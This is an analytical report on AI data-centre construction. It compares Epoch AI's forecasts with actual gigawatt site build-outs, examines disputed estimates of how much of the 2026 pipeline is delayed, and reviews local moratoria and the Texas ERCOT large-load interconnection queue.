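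At Abilene, the seventh building takes the site past 1 GW, and Oracle has not confirmed that one.

The five sites were each forecast to reach 1 GW, but at the end of their respective forecast months they had 0.75, 0.33, 0.39, 0.44 and 0.58 GW, or about 2.5 GW out of 5. The total recovered faster than the individual sites did because Colossus 2 grew well past 1 GW, which offset part of the shortfall elsewhere. Together the five had about 4.2 GW at the end of July 2026 and passed 5 GW around the start of November, three months after the last forecast date. Comparing the total with 5 GW is a little generous to the forecast, which expected some sites to be above 1 GW by July.

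Epoch AI's choice of sites was more accurate than its dates. At the end of November 2026, the five sites it named were still the largest in its database by IT power, and no other tracked site was close to 1 GW. Epoch AI also forecast that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful data centre of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. It now ranks Colossus 2 first, with 1.475 million.

### How Epoch AI gets from an image to a chip count

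Epoch AI first finds sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and occasionally through a neighbouring project. It came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for parts of Prometheus in a New Albany business park. If a lead gives only a county, the researchers search free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite, which arrive roughly every three days and are sharp enough to show cleared land and large roofs. They found an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi, this way and confirmed it by comparing the buildings with Amazon's in Indiana. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

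The researchers then buy sharper images, ideally with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, and count the cooling units and the fans on each. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power they can draw. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates the capacity of each unit from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

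IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment must also remove. Multiplying the result by the peak PUE gives facility power. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling.

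Permits also show what a company plans to build next. The backup generator capacity in an air-quality permit is often close to the whole site's peak power, though at the largest AI sites it is increasingly lower. A permit filed in May 2026 for fourteen more buildings at New Carlisle implied a total of 2.3 GW of facility power. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* uses that permit to project 1,925 MW of IT power in early 2028. Permits matter more than usual at this site because Amazon's standard buildings have no cooling fans visible from outside, so the cooling model doesn't work on them.

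The last step is to work out which chips are inside. Owners sometimes disclose this. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which was consistent with the seven buildings that Epoch AI already considered operational. When nobody has disclosed the chips, the researchers assume that a new building holds the chips its owner was buying a quarter earlier.

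A known chip count can also be used to check the cooling model. SpaceX's share prospectus described about 440,000 Nvidia processors at Colossus 2, with roughly 830 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI took this as the power of the servers alone. It is unlikely to be facility power, because 830 MW is only 1.9 kW per processor, compared with 2.9 kW at Abilene. Epoch AI multiplied the figure by 1.14 to include other computing equipment, which gave 946 MW of IT power. Estimates based on the cooling equipment and the turbines were about 850 MW and 900 MW. Even the lowest of the three estimates puts the site above 1 GW of facility power.

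New Carlisle was first to reach 1 GW, but Abilene now has more compute with less power because it holds different chips. New Carlisle had about 0.63 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of facility power when it passed 1 GW, while Abilene has about 0.88 million.

### Errors in the estimates

The most consequential errors came from counting buildings that looked finished as running. In April 2026 Epoch AI put Abilene's operational facility power at 0.6 GW because four buildings appeared complete. It cut the estimate to 0.3 GW on 23 April, a day after Oracle gave its figure of 200 MW. The cooling count had been right, but nobody could tell from overhead images that two of the buildings were not yet in service.

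The same thing happened at Prometheus, on a larger scale and for longer. Meta houses many of the chips there in weatherproof tents, which go up quickly. A June 2026 version of Epoch AI's data listed the site at 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May. The current figure for that month is 419,000, so the earlier one was about 80% too high. Several tents were structurally complete but had no power, because the gas plants meant to supply them were unfinished.

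An infrared drone video from 31 August showed hot roof vents on only four of the six tents in one group. About 69% of the neighbouring plant's turbine capacity was running, which is consistent with four of the six tents operating. Epoch AI has since based its dates for the remaining tents on the power plants.

Images are much better at disproving a claim than at confirming one. A building with all its cooling equipment may still be waiting for chips or power, but one without it cannot run the chips at full load. On 17 January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would grow to 1.5 GW in April. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported Epoch AI's reply that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling and would probably reach 1 GW in May. That estimate was also more accurate than Epoch AI's forecast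 from November, which had agreed with xAI's schedule of February.

Other errors affect the estimated size of a site. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 GW for a single building. It rejected that result as unrealistic and now gives the building 369 MW of IT power. Where a reference value has been available, the cooling model's estimates have been between 77% and 118% of it. That range probably understates the model's error, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data after finding larger errors.

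Even an accurate estimate of a site's power can give the wrong compute if it assumes the wrong chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, records a revision on 6 November 2026 to a Huawei site in Wuhu, China. The site's estimated power fell only from 199 to 197 MW, but its estimated compute fell by 45% because Epoch AI had changed its view of which chips the site held.

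The database's figures can also be too low. The log does not show Abilene's increase from four buildings to six until 28 October, seven weeks after Oracle reported it. In the meantime, anyone who used the database's figure underestimated the site's compute by a third.

### Hyperion and Fairwater Wisconsin

In November 2025 Epoch AI also projected that two larger sites, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana and Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, would each hold about 5 million H100-equivalents when finished. Both were further from completion. The table compares the projected dates and sizes with the latest ones, multiplying IT power by 1.2 to get facility power.

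| Milestone | November 2025 projection | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, first phase | January 2028 | End of 2028, 1.3 GW |
| Hyperion, last projected phase | No date | End of 2029, 2.5 GW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, first phase | March 2026 | April 2026, 0.44 GW (operational) |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, complete | September 2027, 3.3 GW | May 2028, 2.7 GW |

Fairwater's first building was only a month late, but the plan for the rest of the campus has changed. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected four buildings of around a gigawatt each and described this estimate as more speculative than its others. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* shows that by May 2026 Microsoft had regraded the land for a new design, with nine smaller buildings replacing the later large ones. The planned final size has fallen by only about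 a fifth and the completion date has moved by eight months, but the projection for the end of 2027 has fallen much more, from 3.3 GW to about 0.9 GW.

Hyperion has slipped by about eleven months even though construction is going well. Satellite images from September 2026 show three finished buildings with their cooling almost installed. Two had roofs by 19 April, and Epoch AI usually allows 150 days from roof to operation, so they could have started in mid-September. But the campus depends on new gas plants, and the utility, Entergy Louisiana, expects the first two plants to be running by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* uses that as the start date for all nine buildings. Some could start earlier if Meta finds other power.

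The estimate is still changing quickly. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Hyperion at 1,632 MW of IT power in 2028. Three weeks later, the page for the Hyperion site listed 1,117 MW for 2028 and 2,064 MW for 2029.

With these revisions, some sites will take longer to reach 1 GW than 3.6 years, the longest build time in the November 2025 forecast. On the latest dates, Hyperion will take four years and Fairwater Wisconsin almost five. Prometheus will take more than five, but that counts from land clearing for its first two buildings in April 2022, and Meta has since added tents and rented buildings across the business park. Colossus 2 was fastest partly because xAI began with an existing building. An average build time would be a poor guide to how long a new site will take. Knowing whether the shell already exists and where the power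 will come from would be more useful.

### From advanced sites to announcements in general

All five sites in the one-gigawatt forecast already had chips running when Epoch AI published it. By Epoch's current estimates, their IT power in early November 2025 ranged from 76 MW at Prometheus to 398 MW at New Carlisle. The forecast therefore covered the next few buildings on active campuses, two to eight months ahead. The owners had already spent billions of dollars by that stage, and all five campuses kept growing. The median delay was four months, so it is reasonable to add about four months to similar forecast dates, and considerably more for buildings that must wait for a new power plant, though five sites are too few to make this correction precise.

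These five data centres don't show how often announced projects get built. Epoch AI leaves out sites where construction has not started, so its database never includes projects abandoned while the developer is still looking for power or permits. If companies announced 100 campuses and 20 reached the stage these five had reached, all 20 could be finished and still only 20% of the announced campuses would have been built.

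Selection may also have made the slippage look worse than it usually is. Epoch AI was tracking 13 sites and highlighted those with the earliest dates for 1 GW. A site can make such a list because it is ahead or because its estimate is too optimistic, so the list will tend to overrepresent optimistic estimates. Fayetteville, a borderline inclusion that turned out to be too small, looks like an example.

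Even when a campus is under construction, the forecast can leave out much of its announced capacity. Opportunity Louisiana's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, a state press release, gives the planned size of the Hyperion campus as 5 GW of IT capacity. Epoch AI's projection to the end of 2029 covers about 2.1 GW of that. Meta could build the other 2.9 GW later, or abandon it without missing any date that Epoch AI has given. A realisation rate for announcements has to start from a list of everything companies had promised by a certain day, including the projects that never broke ground. Surveys of the whole pipeline attempt to provide such a list.

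## The dispute over how much of the 2026 data-centre pipeline is late

Sightline Climate (2026), an energy data firm, published the most widely quoted of these surveys on 24 February 2026. It listed 777 data centres of more than 50 MW announced since 2024, with a combined capacity of 190 GW. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW, were due to open worldwide in 2026. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction. The other 11 GW was still at the announced stage, although a large data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. The firm concluded that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 was unlikely to open that year.

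By April, news outlets had turned this estimate into a story that half of America's data centres were delayed or cancelled. SemiAnalysis, which sells a rival dataset, replied in June that the survey missed most of the construction and that its own forecast for the end of 2026 had barely changed. Later counts suggest that Sightline did miss a lot of construction, but that 40% to 50% of what developers promised for 2026 will be late anyway.

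### What Sightline counted

The 16 GW is probably facility power. The firm's release doesn't specify, but *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) describes it as new energy demand.

The range of 30% to 50% was a judgement based partly on 2025, when 26% of the projects due ran late. Olivia Wang, who co-wrote the survey, told Latitude Media that she expected the 2026 projects to do worse because developers had planned the 2025 projects before the worst shortages of labour and equipment. A quarter of the 140 projects had not disclosed where their power would come from.

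An analyst needs a promised date to call a project late, and many companies don't publish one, including Amazon, Meta, Vantage and the Stargate partners, according to Latitude Media. The developer QTS, which does publish dates, had announced almost 5 GW since January 2024. About a quarter of that was due to be running by the end of 2025 but was still under construction after that date. Wang found the longest delays among smaller and newer developers.

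Sightline Climate's database had only nine cancellations, against 777 announced projects. The true number may be higher, because developers seldom announce that they have given up, and Wang told Hiar that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project has been abandoned. But she also told Axios that a record of nearly 6 GW had opened in 2025 and that 2026 was on course to beat it.

### How "delayed" became "cancelled"

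On 1 April Bloomberg published an article about America's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. It used Sightline's figures for the United States alone, where 12 GW was due in 2026. Only a third of that was under construction, according to Futurism's account of the article. According to TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026), Bloomberg's headline was that up to half of the American data centres planned for the year might be delayed or cancelled.

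Other outlets dropped the qualifications. Futurism wrote that the projects not yet under construction would probably be cancelled. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) reported that half of the American data centres due in 2026 "are being delayed or canceled". TechSpot applied the worldwide range of 30% to 50% to the United States and gave the capacity at the announced stage as 16 GW instead of 11 GW. Some headlines omitted the delays and reported half the data centres as cancelled.

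Later articles repeated the same figures as if they were new. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported a market outlook from a firm called Currence. The outlook had the same 777 projects, the same 190, 16, 5 and 11 GW, and the same range for delays, so it can't be an independent count. In October, KIRO 7 published *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026), an article from ProLift, a rigging company. Its headline referred to "nearly half of all planned projects", without limiting the claim to 2026. A forecaster who treated each article as further confirmation would have counted the same February survey several times.

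### Three more counts of late projects

SynMax, which sells satellite analysis of construction sites, reached a similar percentage by a different method. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* repeats its finding, first reported by the Financial Times, that about 40% of AI data-centre sites would be more than three months late. In April images of Shackelford County, SynMax saw six cleared plots, with building work on one. At Milam County it saw one building under construction. OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy replied that their sites were on schedule.

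SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* counts a project as late when its progress on the ground is behind the date in a company's earnings guidance or a data partner's records, so a site can be late even while work continues at full speed. It found several projects running ahead of their public dates, and a cluster of about 4.5 GW that companies had moved to late 2027. Half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared land by June 2024, about 18 months ahead. Much of what was due in the last quarter of 2027 was not keeping to that schedule.

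The Uptime Institute, which certifies and studies data centres, gives a vaguer figure. *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* (Robb, 2026) reports Uptime's finding that half of all planned data centres either won't open or will take longer to build than many expect. Uptime analyst John O'Brien said that many proposals for sites above 100 MW had experienced developers and well-funded investors and had moved quickly, while a similar number had progressed little or stalled. The finding counts delayed projects together with those that never open, so it doesn't show how many announcements eventually fail.

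GlobalData's figure is the most dramatic but the least useful for measuring delay. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reports that 526 of the 583 projects announced in 2025, or 90%, had not reached construction by June 2026. The oldest had been announced 17 months earlier, and according to the same article, an AI data centre normally takes two to three years or more to permit, power and build. A project announced in late 2025 for 2028 could be among the 526 and still be on schedule. GlobalData's ratings of the 526 projects are more informative. It considered 31 highly likely to go ahead, 387 moderately likely and 108 unlikely. Another 149 projects from 2023 had not begun either, which is harder to explain as normal preparation.

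### SemiAnalysis's reply

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) published SemiAnalysis's case on 18 June in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They argued first that the 5 GW figure was far too low. By their satellite count, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than that under construction at sites they were building for themselves, before counting any independent developers' sites. They suspected that Sightline tracked mainly big, well-publicised projects, which are the most likely to slip.

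This comparison is imprecise because the 5 GW covers only capacity due in 2026, while the hyperscalers' total may include buildings due later. But the survey is likely to undercount, because it left out sites under 50 MW and anything announced before 2024. It probably excludes Microsoft's campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, where land clearing began by early 2023, even though two large buildings there started operating in June 2026.

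The second argument was that the late projects had never been credible. A company called Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus, Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found a website with little on it beyond a contact button, and saw no construction in satellite images. APR Energy promised the first phase of a 400 MW campus in Texas for early 2026 while it was still looking for a customer. CloudBurst announced 1.2 GW in San Marcos, Texas, but promised only the first 50 MW for 2026, so a tracker that listed the whole campus as due that year could overstate the delayed capacity by a factor of 24. SemiAnalysis generally considers a project past the risky stage once it has at least two of land, a source of power and permits. It expects most projects that fall short of this to open in 2028 or later, if at all.

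Finally, SemiAnalysis had reviewed its forecast for the end of 2026 throughout the previous six months, and it had changed by about 1% for North American sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for leased sites. This is evidence that no wave of unexpected delays reached the sites it tracks, but not that the forecast is right, since a wrong forecast can also stay the same. The article also predicted that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026 and counts this as a success, but in June the prediction had only matched the company's own guidance.

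Making the second argument also means conceding much of what Sightline Climate claimed. If a developer promised 300 MW for 2026 and nothing opens, the capacity is late, whether or not experts believed the promise. Sightline Climate was estimating what share of announced capacity would open on time, while SemiAnalysis was forecasting how much capacity would exist. Forty percent of announced capacity could therefore fail to open in 2026 without changing a forecast that had already discounted it.

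Both firms have a commercial interest in the dispute. Sightline Climate names the utilities EDF, NextEra and Southern Company among its clients, and its February figures helped launch a newsletter. Knuhtsen and colleagues advertise SemiAnalysis's data-centre model throughout their article. Sightline gains from alarm about hidden delays, and SemiAnalysis gains if other firms' data look careless. Both reserve their full project lists for paying customers, so outsiders can't compare them site by site.

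### Weighting capacity by stage

A simple way to use such a survey is to give each stage a probability of opening on time:

expected capacity = (probability if under construction × GW under construction) + (probability if only announced × GW only announced)

Suppose that 90% of the capacity under construction opens within the year and 10% of the rest does. These weights are only for illustration. With Sightline's February figures, the forecast is

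0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 11 = 5.6 GW

or about a third of the 16 GW that developers had promised.

If 10 GW was really under construction, the extra 5 GW could have come from the 11 GW that the survey listed as announced only, or from projects missing from the survey.

| Case | Under construction | Announced only | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| February survey as published | 5 GW | 11 GW | 5.6 GW |
| 5 GW listed at the wrong stage | 10 GW | 6 GW | 9.6 GW |
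| 5 GW missing from the survey | 10 GW | 11 GW | 10.1 GW |

Either error raises the forecast by more than 70%. By comparison, doubling the weight on announced capacity to 20% adds only 1.1 GW, and cutting the weight on construction from 90% to 70% subtracts 1 GW. Counting the sites under construction correctly therefore matters more than refining the weights for a forecast less than a year ahead.

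Sightline's own forecast implies more than 5.6 GW. If 30% to 50% of the 16 GW is late, 8 to 11.2 GW opens on time. A total of 5.6 GW would also have fallen short of the 2025 record, which Wang expected 2026 to beat. But even if 90% of the 5 GW under construction opened, reaching 8 to 11.2 GW would require a third to three-fifths of the announced capacity to open within about ten months. That is hard to reconcile with building times of 12 to 18 months, so Sightline probably did not regard its 5 GW as a complete count of construction.

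### Checks from later in 2026

Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), published in May, provides the best check on Sightline's range because it uses a different dataset, facility-level records from the data firm Aterio that include permits and satellite images. In the past, about 72% of the data centres due within the following four quarters had opened on time. The bank expected about 60% of capacity to open on time over the next year and roughly 50% over the next two. The expected one-year shortfall of 40% is in the middle of Sightline's range. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, was still citing the bank's range in late September.

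The same research supports SemiAnalysis's claim that Sightline undercounted new capacity. Goldman Sachs put American additions in 2025 at 8.5 GW, while Sightline had counted nearly 6 GW worldwide. New Kerala's *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply Despite Record Hyperscaler Spending* (2026) cites 8.9 GW from the investment bank Jefferies. Part of the gap comes from small and older projects that Sightline's survey deliberately excluded, but a forecaster who used the survey to measure all new capacity would have missed at least 30%.

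Jefferies also repeated Sightline's exercise for the United States. According to The Register, it found in June that 24 GW was due in 2026 and that 12 GW of it was under construction. That 12 GW is more than twice the 4 or 5 GW that various accounts give for Sightline's American figure. Some of the increase may be work that started between February and June, though a large building started in spring would rarely open by December. Jefferies also counted twice as much promised capacity as Sightline, and half of it was still not under construction. With the same illustrative weights, Jefferies' figures give 12 GW.

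Goldman Sachs counted 2.2 GW of American additions in the first quarter and projected 11.5 GW for the rest of the year, for a total of 13.7 GW. To reach that, developers would have to open capacity about 75% faster than they did in the first quarter. The article presents the 11.5 GW as already discounted for delays, but it also gives the scheduled total for the year as 13.6 GW, almost the same as the supposedly discounted total. If the 11.5 GW has not been discounted and only 60% of it opens on time, the year's total would be about 9 GW, which would still be a record.

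Other counts of construction are larger but harder to compare, because they include buildings due in any year. Arnold, in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, cites BloombergNEF's figure of more than 23 GW of IT power under construction worldwide. Data Centre Magazine (2026) gives 25.3 GW for the Americas alone, with tenants committed to 88.9% of it. The Americas can't have more than the whole world, so the two figures must differ in date or definition. If building takes 12 to 18 months and developers had started work at a steady rate, a third to a half of the 25.3 GW, or 8 to 13 GW, would be finished within six months. The true share is lower because starts have been accelerating.

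Weak demand is unlikely to have caused the delays. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that only 1.4% of the space in the main North American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, despite record construction.

SynMax's doubts about individual sites have held up fairly well. In early December, neither Shackelford nor Milam was known to have chips running, although the developers may still hand over finished buildings by year-end. Nobody can score Sightline's forecast until full-year 2026 counts appear.

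### What an ordinary delay looks like

Many late projects are real and not in serious trouble. Nebius, which rents out AI computers, plans a 300 MW campus in New Jersey. In March 2025 the campus's developer, DataOne, promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed what happened from company statements and satellite images.

Suppliers delivered equipment late, which delayed DataOne by about two months. The shell went up quickly, but the mechanical and electrical work inside took much longer. In September an executive announced that the 50 MW building was about to be ready, but images showed cooling equipment for only half of it. The first 25 MW came online around October, three months late, and the full 50 MW in January or February 2026, four or five months late. At the end of 2025 the site was therefore running at about 25%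 of the promised 100 MW. Even so, DataOne finished its first building in 10 or 11 months, which is very fast for the industry.

Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, slipped in smaller steps. In late 2024 the company planned to begin delivering capacity to CoreWeave by the middle of 2025. It then enlarged the project by 70 MW, ran into permitting problems and had to adapt its design to changes in Nvidia's GB200 systems. Its new target was to deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025. Bad weather and construction problems followed. A satellite image from 29 October showed several buildings without chillers, and SemiAnalysis warned its clients that the company would miss the target.

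Delays like these can distort annual statistics. If a building slips from December to February, all of its capacity moves into the next year's total. The second half of Nebius's first building, for example, missed 2025 and was added to the total for 2026. A year can therefore set a record for new capacity even if many of its own projects are late.

The delays also affect customers. In November 2026 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that late deliveries from neoclouds (smaller companies that rent out AI computers) had held down the company's spending on AI infrastructure. Microsoft cut its forecast of annual capital expenditure by $5 billion. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian account of a Business Insider story, lists the story under Nebius and IREN. The cut fits Wang's observation that newer developers have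 the longest delays, but it is small compared with the nearly $750 billion that Arnold expects the 14 largest listed operators to spend in 2026.

### Local opposition and moratoria

Opposition to data centres has grown quickly. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data center hate is snowballing*, reports from Data Center Watch that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. The counts of affected projects are less consistent:

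| Period | Tracker | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | Data Center Watch | At least 75 delayed or cancelled | Over $130 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Relae | 16 stopped | $64 billion |

*AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026) gives second-quarter figures that are lower than the first quarter's but still above the 20 projects of a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) covers only projects that stopped in the third quarter, so its lower figure doesn't mean that opposition weakened. Relae counted 16 such projects, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five.

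Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a much higher total, based on public records and financial information. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) puts Relae's total for everything withdrawn or stalled since 2024 at $271 million, which must be a mistake for $271 billion. Heatmap therefore counts nearly as much in nine months as Relae does in almost three years.

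Dollar totals are also a poor measure of lost capacity, because developers seeking local approval may quote the cost of either an equipped data centre or an empty building with power. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, $260 billion would pay for about 9 GW. At the roughly $10 billion per gigawatt that Crusoe's chief executive gave for the empty building with power, it would pay for 26 GW.

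Much of this capacity will probably reappear elsewhere. Goldman Sachs notes that developers often apply in several regions at once and build only at the best site. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe companies withdrawing before a public vote and refiling in a friendlier county, so one planned data centre can produce both a cancellation and a new announcement. Developers also keep proposing new data centres. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 proposals worldwide for sites of more than 100 MW in the first half of 2026.

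It can also be hard to tell whether opposition caused a withdrawal. When Natelli Investments gave up a 250 MW project in Wake County, North Carolina, residents had been protesting for months, but the company blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction.

In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued in SemiAnalysis that moratoria (temporary bans on new approvals) had almost no effect on capacity because they came in places with little existing or planned capacity. Four Indiana counties with moratoria had no data centres. Maine, whose governor had vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. They accepted that opposition can seriously delay a well-funded project, as it did at Oracle's campus in New Mexico, but considered this rare.

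That argument still holds for 2026 but has become weaker for later years. New York has since begun a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, and Texas, where several of the largest American campuses are under construction, has stopped new approvals. In September, Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) listed New Hampshire, Arizona, Kansas, Ohio and Oklahoma as states where a pause could come next. Developers can respond to a county's refusal by moving to the next county, which they cannot do under a statewide ban.

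Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) found that governments were increasingly adopting restrictions before anyone had proposed a data centre. Counts of cancelled projects will miss the effect of these rules, which would appear instead as fewer announcements, or as more announcements in states that still approve projects.

McLaren describes a November election dominated by ballot measures on data centres, and some Democrats due to lead the House of Representatives have since called for a national moratorium. A federal ban is unlikely soon because it would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, so state and local restrictions are the more immediate risk. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) names Texas and Georgia as high-risk states and considers projects due in 2027 less exposed than later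 ones.

Jefferies' count is less reassuring about 2027. The Register reports that substantial construction had not begun on as much as 80% of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028. Forecasts for those years therefore depend much more than the 2026 forecast did on the share of announced capacity assumed to open on time. In April, Futurism reported Sightline's US figures for 2027 as 6.3 GW under construction and 21.5 GW announced. If 40% of the announced capacity opened on time, it would add 8.6 GW. If new restrictions cut that share to 20%, it would add 4.3 GW. Satellite images could not show this loss, because construction would not have begun.

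## Requests for grid power in Texas and what they predict

Developers usually ask for electricity long before they start building, so lists of their requests could reveal projects that satellite images cannot yet show. One of the longest lists belongs to ERCOT, the operator of the grid that serves most of Texas. On 28 July 2026 the list contained requests for about 498 GW. The grid's record demand is 85.5 GW, according to ERCOT (2026). In March only 3.9 GW of the requested load was running. The total is therefore a poor forecast of data-centre capacity, but the small group of requests in the last stages of approval is a much better one.

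### What a request costs and why one project may file several

Texas law defines a large load as a site with a peak demand of 75 MW or more, as Compute Law Blog explains. OpenAI's Abilene campus is sixteen times that threshold. The developer tells the local utility how much power it wants and when, and the utility passes the request to ERCOT. The request is for the most power the site might draw from the grid, so it is closer to facility power than to IT power. Data centres account for about 90% of all the power requested.

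Joining the list costs almost nothing. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026) reported in June that a developer only had to fill in an information form. The first real expense is the grid study, which has a minimum fee of $100,000, or about 0.0003% of the $30 billion that Epoch AI gives as the typical cost of a 1 GW data centre.

Because new connections take years, a place in the queue can be worth far more than the fee. Some firms make a business of selling or leasing land that has a connection or will soon get one, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. A landowner with no tenant and no plans to build therefore has a reason to apply.

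Companies that do intend to build may apply in several places. Suppose a cloud company wants one 500 MW campus and requests power at three sites. The queue grows by 1,500 MW, although the company will withdraw two of the requests once it has chosen a site. If two developers competing for the company as a tenant each request 500 MW at other sites, the queue contains 2,500 MW for one 500 MW data centre. Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* attributes many of the "phantom" requests in Texas to large cloud companies comparing sites in this way.

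### SemiAnalysis's estimate of phantom demand

In April 2026 ERCOT was assessing more than 410 GW of requests, over 87% of it for data centres. Knuhtsen and colleagues judged 311 GW of that total to be phantom demand, which leaves about 99 GW. They argue that announcing a project is far easier than building one, so developers and landowners file requests based on preliminary power estimates, often without financing, a grid study or equipment on order. They see the same pattern across the country, where requests rose from over 500 GW in December 2025 to over 1,000 GW six months later.

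ERCOT's records give some support to the estimate. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that 321 GW of requests had no submitted studies in April, close to SemiAnalysis's 311 GW. But a missing study doesn't prove that a project is phantom, because a serious developer who applied in March would also have had no study by April. Speculators can also pay for studies, so some projects that have them may be phantom too.

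World chip supply is another reason to doubt the total. The memory shortage limits new AI servers to roughly 34 to 40 GW of facility power a year worldwide through 2027. At that rate, the 450 GW or so that data centres had requested in Texas by July would take the world's entire output for 11 to 13 years. Some of those data centres would do ordinary computing, and chip output will grow, but most of the 450 GW cannot be AI capacity that opens in Texas around 2030.

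### How Senate Bill 6 filters requests

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, partly to deter speculative requests. Developers must now show that they control the site, for example with a deed, a lease or an option to buy. They must pay the study fee and disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state that could lead them to drop this one. They must also let the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency, which is known as curtailment.

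These terms deter different people. Proof of site control stops a developer from applying for land it has no claim to, although an option to buy may be a cheap way to meet the requirement. The disclosure rule lets ERCOT identify duplicate requests within Texas, but not one the same developer has made in another state, such as Ohio. Curtailment probably deters few speculators, since they don't expect to run a data centre. It matters more to genuine operators, who have to decide whether their backup generators can power the site during an emergency.

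ERCOT screens requests more strictly than the law requires. It used to study them one at a time, but in 2026 it began to study them together in a one-off round called Batch Zero. Developers in this round must post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW campus. That is 500 times the minimum study fee but less than 0.2% of the finished data centre's cost.

ERCOT sorts the projects into two groups. Base loads are the most advanced, and the study takes them as given. Allocated loads share the remaining grid capacity, and ERCOT will tell each project how many megawatts it can have in each year from 2028 to 2032. ERCOT's *Batch Study Update* (2026) describes a "commitment gate" after the study, at which developers must commit to their allocation or drop out.

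In *ERCOT Update*, ERCOT's chief executive, Vegas (2026), gave state senators a preliminary count of the projects that had qualified. The last column divides the gigawatts by the number of projects.

| Status on 28 July 2026 | Projects | Requested | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 150 | 65 GW | 430 MW |
| Base or allocated, undecided | 49 | 25 GW | 510 MW |
| Allocated load | 127 | 114 GW | 900 MW |
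| Excluded, no technical model | 47 | 20 GW | 430 MW |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW | 870 MW |

About 205 GW, or 41% of the total, was eligible. The projects without a study were on average twice as large as the base loads. Developers who have to pay for land, equipment and security have a reason to request only the power they need, while entering a larger number on an information form costs nothing extra. Forecasters who give every gigawatt in the queue the same chance of being built will therefore overestimate the total by more than those who start from the number of projects.

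Some eligible projects were not well prepared. By 20 August ERCOT had reviewed 290 of the technical models that show how a site would behave on the grid, and only about 18% were acceptable at first.

### What happened to the queue

The queue more than tripled in the 13 months after the law passed.

| Date | Requests |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 63 GW |
| June 2025 | 156 GW |
| November 2025 | 226 GW |
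| Start of April 2026 | 410 GW |
| June 2026 | 474 GW |
| 28 July 2026 | 498 GW |

The figures for 2024 and November 2025 come from Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, and the June 2025 figure comes from White & Case's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue* (2025).

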